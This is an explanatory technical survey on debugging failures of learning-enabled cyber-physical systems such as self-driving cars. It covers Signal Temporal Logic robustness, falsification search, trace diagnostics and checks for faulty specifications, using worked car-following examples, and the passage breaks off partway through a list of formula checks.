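# Debugging and error explanation for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems using simulation and formal specifications

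## What is a failed simulated run, and what would explain it?

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine controlled by software, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. Many of these machines now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. This is usually a neural network that interprets camera images or chooses steering commands. Before using such a machine in the real world, engineers test it in a simulator, where a program checks each run against a requirement written in a formal language. Debugging starts when a run violates the requirement. The engineers then have a recording of, for example, a car that hit something or came too close, and they need to work out what went wrong and what to change.

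Engineers rely this heavily on simulation because formally verifying these systems is mostly impractical. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that analysts can verify small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) still calls full verification before deployment unrealistic and adds that engineers can typically check black-box neural components only by experiment.

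### The closed loop

Take automatic emergency braking, the case that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, analysed. A camera photographs the road, a neural network decides whether the picture contains an obstacle, a controller sets the brakes from the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle, and the car slows. Because the car has slowed, the next photograph differs from the one the camera would otherwise have taken. This is the closed loop: the system's actions change the world and so change what the system senses next. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, write it as three equations:

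$$z = h(\xi, env), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad \dot{\xi} = f(\xi, u, env)$$

Here $\xi$ is the state of the machine (position, heading, speed), $env$ is its surroundings, $h$ is the sensor and $z$ its reading, $g$ is the controller, $u$ is the command it issues, and $f$ is the physics that turns the command into motion. In the test car, $g$ is entirely a neural network. An obstacle on the track can change the car's path only by changing a reading $z$ at some moment, after which the rest of the path is different.

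In many driving systems $g$ is a chain of modules. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, which gathers and combines the sensor data; localisation, which works out where the car is (unrelated to *fault* localisation); planning, which chooses a short path; and control, which turns the path into speed and steering commands. An end-to-end system replaces the chain with learned models that turn sensor data into commands. Both kinds of system run their software repeatedly, and a module may run hundreds or thousands of times in a single simulated drive. Each output influences later inputs, and Shaw and colleagues count this feedback among the main reasons root causes are hard to find.

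*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a toolkit for simulation-based analysis of systems with learned components, describes a crash that illustrates the difficulty. A simulated car approaches a broken-down vehicle with traffic cones in front of it. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and conventional software starts a lane change when the estimate drops below 15 m. In one scene the broken-down vehicle was orange, and the network missed the cones against it. The car stayed in its lane, still well clear of everything, so a recording of its distance to the cones would have looked normal at that point. The lane change then began too late, and the car hit the vehicle.

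Small errors can do as much damage as a gross error like a missed object if they keep pushing in one direction. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested each of three public steering networks twice on 90 simulated scenarios. In the open-loop test, the network only received images from the scenario, and it passed if its average steering error was under 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network drove the car, and it passed if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane centre. The three networks passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test in 40, 57 and 53 scenarios respectively. In one of these scenarios, the error on every image was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. Only twice did a network fail the open-loop test but pass the closed-loop one, and in both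 cases the road was too short for the drift to grow.

Those networks date from a 2016 competition, but the effect has survived, though this depends on what one compares. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a 2026 correlation study of two driving benchmarks, found a strong rank correlation (0.90) between a score from four-second open-loop snippets and a score from closed-loop routes that last minutes. It proposes that the remaining disagreement comes from a "snowball effect", in which deviations too small to matter over four seconds cascade over a long route. Ul Haq and colleagues had found correlations below 0.5, but they correlated scenarios for one network at a time, while the newer study compares scores across driving models. An open-loop score can rank models quite well and still be a poor guide for debugging, which requires knowing which particular runs will end in a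 crash.

The structural reason, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that open-loop testing scores a model on situations an expert driver got into, while closed-loop testing scores it on situations its own driving led to. A model that imitates human drivers has seen few examples of a car halfway out of its lane, so once it is there, its next errors tend to be larger. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this compounding in current driving models. A model can also recover from errors in closed-loop driving. A car that drifts left may detect the drift and steer back, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may catch her in the next, well before braking becomes urgent. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists both error accumulation and the ability to recover among the things that open-loop tests cannot measure. A perception error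 in a failed run is therefore weak evidence by itself of what caused the failure, since successful runs probably contain many such errors too.

### Writing the requirement down

"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a program to check. The usual formal language for such requirements is Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which describes how real-valued signals such as speed or distance may behave over time. Its smallest formula is a predicate, a comparison such as $gap > 2$. Engineers combine predicates with the ordinary connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$), and with three temporal operators:

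- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, *always*: $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, *eventually*: $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that window.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, *until*: $\psi$ becomes true at some moment in the window, and $\varphi$ holds at all times before it.

Corso and colleagues give two typical specifications. The formula $\mathbf{F}_{[0,100]}(d_{goal} < 10)$ requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. The formula $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\infty]}\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$ forbids two aircraft from ever being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

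A plain reading of these formulas yields true or false. For debugging and for search it is far more useful to have a number, the robustness $\rho$, for how far the recorded run (the trace, $w$) is from breaking the formula. Four rules cover most specifications in practice:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) > c,\; w,\; t) &= f(x(t)) - c\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; w,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\; w,\; t)\\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\; w,\; t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, w, t),\; \rho(\psi, w, t)\big)\\
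\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\; w,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\; w,\; t')
\end{aligned}
$$

A predicate's robustness, $\rho$, is the margin by which the signal exceeds the threshold. The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum over its two parts, and that of an "always" formula is the minimum over time. "Or" and "eventually" use the maximum instead. Negation flips the sign. The rule for "always" therefore follows from the rule for "eventually", since $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ is $\neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$ and $-\max(-\rho)$ equals $\min\rho$.

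*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a monitoring tool, illustrates the result with two responses of a textbook controller under the requirement that a signal never exceed 1.1. One response peaks 0.048 below the limit, so its robustness is +0.048. The other exceeds the limit by as much as 0.198, so its robustness is −0.198. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the specification, and a negative value means that it violates it. Zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes. For example, a gap of exactly 2 m violates "greater than 2" but satisfies "at least 2", and the margin is zero in both cases.

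### A car that follows too closely

Suppose a car with a neural detector follows a lead car. The detector finds the lead car in the camera image and estimates how far away it is, and the planning software brakes when the estimate gets small. The requirement is that the gap always exceeds 2 m during a four-second run:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(gap > 2)$$

The simulator records the true gap once a second, using its own coordinates rather than the detector's estimate. If the specification were checked against the estimate, an unsafe run would pass whenever the detector overestimated the gap by enough.

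| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Margin, gap − 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The robustness is the smallest margin, −0.5, and the violation is at 3 s. The car has dropped back to a legal distance by 4 s, but this doesn't change the minimum. The once-a-second sampling does matter a little because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, discrete-time STL is evaluated only at the sampled instants. The true gap may have been smaller than 1.5 m between samples, and if it shrank continuously from 6 m to 1.5 m, it must have passed 2 m before 3 s.

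Suppose the detector lost the lead car between 0.5 and 1.5 s, say because of low sun, and the car coasted when it should have begun to brake. The sample in that interval has a margin of 10 m. The value −0.5 comes entirely from the sample at 3 s, when the detector may have been working perfectly and the brakes were already fully on.

The minimum also discards other information. If the requirement includes a speed limit of 30 m/s and the car peaked at 25 m/s, the speed predicate has a margin of 5 and the conjunction is $\min(-0.5, 5) = -0.5$. The speed margin does not affect this result, even if a slower car would have stopped in time. The minimum also compares metres with metres per second as though they were the same unit.

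### Searching for failures

Nobody waits for such a run to turn up by luck. Falsification is the deliberate search for a scene whose trace violates the specification. The scene is the list of parameter values from which a simulated run starts: in the car-following case, the initial gap, how hard the lead car brakes, its colour, the height of the sun, perhaps the density of fog. Write $\theta$ for those values and $sim(\theta)$ for the trace that the simulator produces from them. Falsification is then a minimisation:

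$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \rho(\varphi,\; sim(\theta),\; 0)$$

A search program picks a scene, runs it, computes the robustness, and uses the result to choose the next scene. When the robustness is negative, the program has found a counterexample. In the more general problem that Corso and colleagues describe, an adversary may choose disturbances at every time step, and the search can use any cost function that separates safe runs from unsafe ones. Robustness is the natural choice when the requirement is in temporal logic.

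Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, a numeric margin can guide the search for failures. Two runs with smallest gaps of 9 m and 2.3 m both pass, but only the second is a sensible place to look for a failure nearby. This guidance helps more when failures are rarer. When Dreossi and colleagues tried their toolkit on a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, 38 of 1,000 configurations broke the requirement, so unguided sampling would have been enough. Failures in a mature driving system can be extremely rare, and an unguided search may run for a very long time without finding one.

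The search runs over scene parameters instead of raw images because a few parameters for positions, colours and light keep the search small and its results recognisable as roads. Dreossi and colleagues calculate that a 1,000 by 600 pixel camera can produce $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ different pictures, nearly all of them random noise. Robustness is still hard to minimise. It has kinks, because the worst moment can jump from one instant to another as the scene changes, and signals with large numerical values can dominate it, which is the same problem as with metres and metres per second.

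The final output is a list of bad scenes. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* has an example close to the one above, in which a car must stay 5 m from the objects in front of it. The program prints one table of the scenes that violated the requirement and another of all the others, with a robustness value for each sample. The first table doesn't show which entries in a row mattered to the failure. If a failing scene has a red lead car, light fog, a wet road and a 20 m starting gap, the counterexample lists all four in the same way, though any of them may be irrelevant.

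A counterexample shows that a particular run failed, but not why. In the paper on the toolkit, Dreossi and colleagues describe the crash with the orange vehicle as the falsifier discovering that the network cannot detect cones in front of an orange car. Strictly, the falsifier found only that one scene containing an orange car ended in a crash. The colour was very likely responsible, but showing this requires other runs, such as the same scene with a grey car or other scenes with orange ones. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the failure would happen. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems, both of which require a probability model of the environment that plain falsification does not need.

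### Localisation, explanation, repair

Debugging begins once testing has shown that the system failed. Shaw and colleagues divide it into three tasks, as is done for conventional software. Fault localisation identifies where the fault is, such as in a component, a signal or a line of code. Explanation works out how the input led to the failure. Repair changes the system so that the failure no longer occurs, ideally without causing new ones.

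In this vocabulary, a failure is what appears in the trace, and the fault is the defect in the system that caused it. For the car-following run, the failure is a gap of 1.5 m at 3 s. A good answer to the localisation question might be "the detector, on the frames between 0.5 and 1.5 s". An explanation would add that low sun pushed the detector's confidence below its threshold, that the planner treats an undetected car as absent, and that at this speed one second without braking uses up the whole safety margin. The repair could be more training images with low sun, or it could equally be a two-line change that makes the planner keep treating a car as present for a second after the detector loses it. The localisation answer gives no reason to prefer either repair.

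In conventional software, the tasks usually come in that order. The order seems less natural with a learned component, because a fault has no obvious location in a network with millions of weights set by training. Engineers may well understand precisely when a detector fails, and repair it with new data, without locating the fault inside the network.

### The possible culprits

When a system containing a neural network fails, the network is only one of at least six possible sources of the failure.

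A run may fail because the scene makes the specification impossible to satisfy. If the lead car starts 2.5 m ahead and brakes at once, no software could keep the gap above 2 m, so the failure reveals no fault in the system. Dreossi and colleagues replace the network in the braking system with an imaginary one that classifies every picture correctly, then look for inputs on which the car still violates the specification. Better perception would not have helped on those inputs. The scene may be impossible, or the fault may lie in other software, such as a braking controller that reacts too gently. Falsification can also target conventional controllers. VerifAI's tutorial includes searches for failures of two standard textbook types of lane-keeping controller, in a car with no learned components.

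Sometimes the learned component is at fault. In the same 2017 paper, Dreossi and colleagues showed the image classifier AlexNet pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying the car's position and the brightness. AlexNet tended to recognise the car when it was in one of the two lanes but had more trouble when it was in the middle of the road. They suspected that this was because the training data held too few pictures of cars in that position.

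An interaction between parts is the most troubling possible explanation, because each part may be acceptable by its own standards. The steering network whose error never exceeded 1° had passed its component test. In the orange-car crash, the network missed the cones, but the outcome also depended on the 15 m trigger for the lane change, the cruising speed and the reaction time. The search could vary the last two. With a slower car, the same perception error might have been harmless.

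The specification can be at fault too. A gap below 2 m for a moment may be tolerable if the car recovers quickly, and an engineer who thinks so might prefer this formula:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\big(gap \le 2 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}(gap > 2)\big)$$

This specification requires that whenever the gap is 2 m or less, it must exceed 2 m again within a second. Its robustness on the five samples in the table is +1, so the same drive, with the same detector and brakes, now counts as a success. Robustness can also measure something other than what the reader expects. Yamaguchi and colleagues discuss a requirement that a request signal of at least 3 must be followed by a grant signal of at least 3 within five time units. One of their traces has robustness −1, although the grant fell short by 2, because the robustness here measures how much weaker the request would have had to be for the requirement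 not to apply.

The simulator itself can also cause a failure. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated image sequences to real ones and compared each network's average error on the two. For two of the three networks, the errors were within 2.5° of each other in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, Chauffeur, this was true of only 66%, and in every other pair the error was larger on the simulated images, possibly because the network had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. Some of Chauffeur's simulated failures would therefore be false alarms. Simulator results are also not always repeatable. The 2026 benchmark study mentioned earlier reports that the same driving model's score in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, varies by about five points when only the random seed changes. If an engineer changes one thing in a failed scene and the failure disappears, they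 cannot conclude that the change removed it unless they know the failure would have recurred otherwise.

### One run or many

An engineer with the car-following trace can ask why *this* run failed or why runs like it fail, and the answers can differ. Suppose a search has collected 200 failing scenes, and 170 of them have low sun. This strongly suggests that the detector has trouble in low sun, and is a good reason to collect more images at dusk. But it does not establish that low sun caused any particular one of the 170 failures, since the lead car may have braked so hard that the light made no difference. Conversely, a complete and correct explanation of a single crash may depend on a coincidence of positions that will never recur.

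Explaining many runs is a statistical task that involves tabulating the failing and passing scenes and looking for the conditions that separate them. Explaining one run involves altering it and simulating it again to see whether the failure still happens. Elimelech and colleagues base their approach to the single run on actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular past event. They contrast it with the more familiar kind of causal analysis, which builds probabilistic models from many past cases to predict new ones. For a rare failure, there may be no collection of similar cases to learn from.

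Explaining a single run requires deciding what counts as the same failure, a question that hardly arises when analyzing many runs together. In one of Elimelech and colleagues' examples, a car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Without the second obstacle, the car still crashes, but in a different way, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. To tell such failures apart, Yaacov and colleagues give each run a status value, 1 for success and a different negative number for each user-defined type of failure. In their example, the number identifies the obstacle the car hit. The car-following run has no such obvious label. If an engineer clears the fog from the scene and the smallest gap changes from 1.5 m at 3 s to 1.8 m at 4 s, somebody has to decide whether this is the old failure, slightly milder and later, or a new one.

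## Where in the run was the specification broken?

In the car-following run, the violation is easy to find because only one entry in the column of margins is negative. Violations of requirements with nested temporal operators are harder to find this way, because they come from a stretch of behaviour, often across several signals. Trace diagnostics takes a failed trace and its specification and identifies the parts of the trace that account for the violation. It needs only those two inputs, so it works the same way whether or not the car contains a neural network.

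Suppose the requirement is that whenever the lead car brakes, the gap recovers to more than 10 m within 3 s:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,6]}\big(brake \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}(gap > 10)\big)$$

A simulated run produces these ten samples:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car braking | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
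| Gap (m) | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 13 |

The gap doesn't get back above 10 m until 8 s, which is too late for the braking at 2 s and also too late for the braking at 3 s. (If the gap had still been 12 m at both of those moments, the formula would have held on the spot, because "eventually" includes the present. People who say "recovers" probably don't mean that.)

### Passing the violation down the formula

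*Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants* (Ferrère, Maler and Ničković, 2015) proposed explaining a violation by a temporal implicant, a fragment of the trace that is enough to establish the violation. Any trace that agrees with the fragment also violates the formula, whatever its values elsewhere. The idea comes from propositional logic, where an implicant is a partial assignment of truth values that decides a formula.

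The search for a fragment starts at the top of the formula's syntax tree and works down. Write $V(\varphi,t)$ for a set of facts that explains why $\varphi$ is false at time $t$, and $S(\varphi,t)$ for a set that explains why it is true. For a sampled trace, the rules are in outline:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(p,t) &= \{\,p \text{ is false at } t\,\}\\
V(\neg\varphi,t) &= S(\varphi,t)\\
V(\varphi\wedge\psi,t) &= V(\varphi,t) \text{ or } V(\psi,t), \text{ for one part that is false}\\
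V(\varphi\vee\psi,t) &= V(\varphi,t)\cup V(\psi,t)\\
V(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,t) &= V(\varphi,t') \text{ for one } t'\in[t+a,t+b] \text{ at which } \varphi \text{ is false}\\
V(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,t) &= \bigcup_{t'\in[t+a,t+b]} V(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" is false if either part is false, and an "always" is false if its condition fails at any moment in its window. An "or" is false only if both parts are, and an "eventually" only if its condition fails at every moment in its window. The rules for $S$ are the reverse, so an "eventually" is true if its condition holds at just one moment.

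For the braking requirement, it helps to rewrite the implication as "not braking, or the gap recovers". The descent then has four steps:

1. The outermost operator is "always", so one bad moment will do. The candidates are 2 s and 3 s. Choose 2 s.
2. At 2 s the "or" is false, so both of its halves need an explanation.
3. "Not braking" is false because the lead car is braking. Record that fact at 2 s.
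4. "The gap recovers" is false because no sample in the next three seconds exceeds 10 m. Record the gap at 2, 3, 4 and 5 s.

This gives five facts from the twenty values in the table. The 4 m gap at 5 s is the smallest in the run, but it matters no more than the others because the formula depends only on whether each sample exceeds 10 m.

### Choosing between explanations

Choosing 3 s in the first step would have produced a different fragment, with the braking at 3 s and the gap from 3 to 6 s. The two fragments are logically equally good, but an engineer might prefer the earlier one because early problems often lead to later ones. Choosing by robustness would select the later one because its violation is larger. The largest gap in the three seconds after 3 s was 7 m, which is 3 m short of the requirement, compared with 9 m in the three seconds after 2 s, which is only 1 m short.

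The choice of bad sample sometimes also affects the length of the explanation. Suppose the requirement is that within 3 s the gap rises above 10 m and then stays there for 3 s, which is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(gap > 10)$, and that a program checks it from 2 s onwards. The steady period could begin at 2, 3, 4 or 5 s, so the explanation has to rule out all four. A program that always takes the earliest bad sample lists the gaps at 2, 3, 4 and 5 s. But the sample at 5 s lies inside all four periods, so it alone rules them out. In continuous time there are infinitely many possible starting moments, and reusing the same bad moment keeps the explanation short.

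The four-sample list shows that the descent can return more facts than are needed to guarantee a violation. A fragment is minimal if removing any fact would lose that guarantee, and the list is not minimal because three of its four facts can be removed. A minimal fragment need not be the smallest or the only one. Both five-fact fragments for the braking requirement are minimal. Confirming that one of the five facts is needed requires checking whether some trace that agrees with the other four could satisfy the formula, and such checks can take a great deal of computation for large formulas.

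The test also does not account for physics. The gap at 4 s has to stay in the first fragment because nothing in the formula rules out the gap jumping from 7 m to 11 m and dropping to 4 m a second later, which two real cars could hardly do. An engineer who knows how cars move would probably accept a shorter explanation than the test requires.

A sufficient fragment also does not tell the engineer what to change. If the gap had been 11 m at 2 s, the first fragment would disappear, but the run would still have failed because of the braking at 3 s. The method is useful for nested formulas, but for the simpler requirement that the gap always exceed 2 m, it returns only the sample at 3 s, which the engineer already had from the robustness calculation.

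### After the first violation

A long simulation may break its specification several times, and engineers may want to know about each violation, or to watch the run while it is still going. After every new sample, the ordinary online monitor for STL computes upper and lower bounds on the robustness the run could still reach. Once the upper bound is negative, every continuation of the run violates the specification. The upper bound can never rise, so it stays negative from then on, and its sign cannot be used to detect later violations.

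*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) shows how a monitor can miss what happens after a first violation, using a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20 and peaks at 15 at time 30, where the monitor's upper bound on robustness reaches −5. The vehicle is back under the limit at 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45, but the bound stays at −5, so the monitor shows neither the recovery nor the second violation. An earlier remedy resets the monitor after each violation, which separates the episodes but does not show how the severity changes within them.

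Their alternative starts from a "violation epoch", a set of pairs that each consist of a predicate and a moment. The program collects these pairs by descending the formula much as above, but without choosing among them. An implicant needs only one bad moment for a false "always", while the epoch keeps all of them. For the braking requirement it holds seven facts: the braking at 2 and 3 s, and the gap at each second from 2 to 6 s. This is more than the verdict requires, but the second missed deadline stays visible.

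The Boolean causation monitor then asks at each moment whether the newest sample has joined the epoch. If it has, the moment counts as a cause of the violation. (A matching verdict covers causes of satisfaction.) Otherwise the moment is irrelevant. A quantitative version gives a distance instead of a yes or no. Write $b$ for the current time, $U$ for the ordinary upper bound and $D$ for the distance from being a cause of violation:

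$$
\begin{aligned}
D(f(x)>0,\,t) &= f(x(b)) \text{ if } t=b, \text{ otherwise the largest possible value}\\
D(\mathbf{G}_{I}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in t+I} D(\varphi,t')\\
D(\mathbf{F}_{I}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in t+I} \max\big(D(\varphi,t'),\,U(\mathbf{F}_{I}\varphi,t)\big)\\
D(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t) &= \min\big(\max(D(\varphi,t),U(\psi,t)),\,\max(U(\varphi,t),D(\psi,t))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first rule gives old samples the largest possible value, so that only the current one can count. Under the rules for "eventually" and "or", a bad sample also isn't a cause until the subformula around it can no longer be satisfied. At 5 s in the braking run, the current gap is 6 m short of the threshold and the best gap since 2 s was 1 m short, so the distance is −1, the larger of −6 and −1. The same calculation at 6 s, for the braking at 3 s, gives −3, the larger of −4 and −3.

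| Time (s) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor | undecided | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Causation monitor | irrelevant | violation, −1 | violation, −3 | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The gap at 7 s is 8 m, still below the threshold, but the causation monitor has already returned to "irrelevant" because the lead car stopped braking after 3 s and no deadline is pending. The monitor flags 5 and 6 s, when the deadlines passed, but not 2 and 3 s, when the lead car braked. The engineer has to look at the epoch to trace the flag back to the braking.

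One of the paper's examples follows the same pattern. A car that exceeds a speed of 10 must decelerate within 5 time units, but it passes 10 at time 20 and doesn't begin to slow until 30. The ordinary monitor detects the violation at 25 and never changes its verdict, while the causation monitor marks the period from 25 to 30 and then stops. The causation monitor's distance is −3 at time 30 and +5 at 35. Switching to it loses nothing, because Zhang and colleagues prove that its lowest distance so far always equals the ordinary monitor's upper bound.

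They tested the monitors on two standard industrial benchmarks, Toyota's model of an engine's fuel control and a model of an automatic transmission. Neither contains a learned component. In one fuel-control run, the ordinary monitor detected the first violation, just after time 15, but missed the recovery and four later violations. The causation monitors showed them all. The evidence that this extra detail is useful consists of plots, and no engineers took part in the evaluation. On the simplest fuel-control requirement, monitoring took 15.1 milliseconds per run with the quantitative causation monitor and 14.6 with the ordinary one. Simulation and monitoring together took about a second. The longest average monitoring time was 96.1 milliseconds, for the Boolean causation monitor on the transmission model.

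### Diagnoses in an engineer's vocabulary

A list of predicates and moments still needs some interpretation, and it gets longer as the formula does. Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) object to such lists for these reasons in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*. They work with satellite engineers, whose 361 traces average 438,224 records each and whose requirements mention spikes, oscillations and overshoots. Each of these terms expands into a long logical formula, and a diagnosis that refers to parts of that formula may mean little to the engineer who wrote "spike".

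TD-SB-TemPsy explains violations in terms of the fixed set of patterns that engineers use to write requirements in its language, such as "rises", "spike" and "if-then". For each pattern, the tool lists a few violation causes, which are recognisable ways for a signal to break it. Each cause is paired with a diagnosis, which is the few values worth showing when that cause applies, and there are 34 pairs in total. For every part of the requirement that the trace violates, the tool checks the relevant causes in a fixed order and prints the diagnosis for the first one that holds.

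The "if-then" pattern can be violated because the required response never came or because it came at the wrong time. In the braking run, the gap recovers at 8 s. If one counts from the end of the braking at 3 s, the diagnosis would be the interval from 3 to 8 s and its length, 5 s. An engineer can see at once that the recovery was two seconds late. The temporal implicant does not include 8 s, because the late recovery does not contribute to the violation.

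A diagnosis that stops at the first cause can miss other violations. One of the paper's examples requires an angle signal to contain a spike less than 90° high and less than half a second wide. The trace has two spikes, both far too high and, at 1.8 and 4.2 s, far too wide. The diagnosis gives only the height of the spike that came closest to the limit, about 150°. An engineer who corrected the height would then find that the spike was still too wide.

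For each cause in the catalogue, Boufaied and colleagues used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check that no trace can exhibit the cause and still satisfy the pattern. They cannot guarantee that the catalogue covers every way of violating a pattern, so the tool sometimes returns nothing. People also have to write the catalogue by hand, and according to the paper, the method would not work for languages like STL, where operators can nest in any order.

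The main evaluation paired each of the 361 satellite traces with each of 98 requirements, giving 35,378 pairs. The requirements had taken about 80 hours to elicit, formalise and validate. In 13,426 pairs, the trace did not record any of the signals in the requirement. For another 2,328, an existing checker could not decide within one minute whether the trace satisfied the requirement. The test set was the 14,940 violations among the remaining 19,624 pairs. TD-SB-TemPsy finished within a minute on about 83.66% of these violations and produced a diagnosis for about 99.84% of those it finished, so it diagnosed roughly five in six violations overall. On a smaller set from the fuel-control benchmark, it produced a diagnosis every time.

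These figures are weaker evidence about debugging than they appear. Many of the violations arose because the test applied requirements for one phase of the mission, such as launch, to traces from ordinary operation, so there was nothing to debug. The hardest pairs may well have been among the 2,328 that the checker could not handle. The test also counts any diagnosis as a success, whether or not it would have helped someone. But the engineers helped define and validate the catalogue, which is some reason to expect they would find its output readable.

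### Changing the requirement until the run passes

In *Search-based Trace Diagnostic*, Araujo, Caldas and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the handwritten catalogue. Their tool, Diagnosis, alters the requirement rather than the trace. The engineer first marks which parts of the requirement may change, for instance two thresholds and the "and" between them. Diagnosis then generates many variants, checks each against the failed trace, and looks for what distinguishes the variants that pass from those that fail.

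The program creates new variants through an evolutionary search. It changes a number or an operator in one variant, or swaps matching pieces between two. It prefers variants close to the original, because if a variant differs in six places and passes, it's hard to tell which of the six changes mattered. It measures closeness with the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences. Once the program has enough passing and failing variants, it summarises them in a decision tree.

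In the paper's running example, a car must stay within 20 cm of its planned path and more than 50 cm from an obstacle. According to the tree, the failed run would pass only if the permitted deviation were above about 548 cm and the required clearance below about 0.69 cm. If the requirement used "or" instead of "and", either change would be enough. An engineer can see from these thresholds that the car broke both parts of the requirement, straying more than five metres from its path and coming within 7 mm of the obstacle without hitting it.

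The answer is readable, but in this case the search uses more computation than necessary. The two thresholds are the largest deviation and the smallest clearance in the trace, and a program can find both in a single pass. The search should be more useful when the requirement is nested or the operators themselves are in doubt, because a single pass won't show which edit matters in those cases.

Araujo and colleagues ran 34 experiments on 17 pairs of a trace and a requirement it violated, taken from two automotive systems and one robotic system. In 33 experiments, the tool produced what they count as an informative diagnosis within 47 hours. In the other, it found nothing in five days. They argue that such waits are acceptable in industries like satellites, where development takes years. That seems fair for a single puzzling failure, but it would be too slow for a team whose falsifier has returned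 200 counterexamples.

The tree lists changes to the requirement that would make this run pass. One of them, a clearance limit of 0.69 cm, measures how badly the car did and should not be used as a new limit.

### Only the symptom

All of these methods can identify only the signals that appear in the specification. For the original car-following run, they would point to the small gap at 3 s and not to the earlier frames in which the detector lost the lead car. Knowing when the violation happened still narrows the search a little, because the engineer can ignore everything recorded after it.

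An engineer can extend the diagnosis to the detector by writing a second requirement, for example that the detector's distance estimate always stays within 2 m of the true gap. Diagnosing that requirement would mark the frames in which the detector lost the car. But neither formula describes how a lost frame leads to late braking. To find that out, someone has to change the scene and rerun the simulation, or look inside the software. CPSDebug and HINT, two tools that analyze the software's internals, start from trace diagnoses of this kind.

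## Could the specification or the simulator be wrong?

Trace diagnosis takes the formula and the trace as given. But the formula may misstate the requirement, the scene may make it impossible for any car to pass the test, or the simulator may give a different result when rerun. In any of these cases, the diagnosis can be correct and still leave the engineer with nothing to repair. Checking for most of these problems takes little work compared with searching for a cause.

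### Mistakes in the formula

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed people who knew temporal logic and asked them to translate English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a car's speed $v$ should go above 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote:

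$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(v>100 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(v>100)\big)$$

Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its "if" part is false, and "eventually" needs only one such moment. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the 20 seconds from time 0 are enough. A parked car passes. The correction drops the implication:

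$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(v>100)$$

A tautology can't cause a false alarm, since no trace violates it, but it hides every real failure. Other mistakes make a formula too strict, so that a good run looks like a failure. Dokhanchi and colleagues wrote a program that looks for signs of both without running the system. It makes three checks, and a formula that fails one goes back to its writer before the next:

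- **Validity.** Is there a trace that satisfies the formula, and is there one that violates it? If no trace can satisfy it, every run will count as a failure, whatever the system does.
- **Redundancy.** Where the formula joins several parts with "and", do the other parts already imply one of them?
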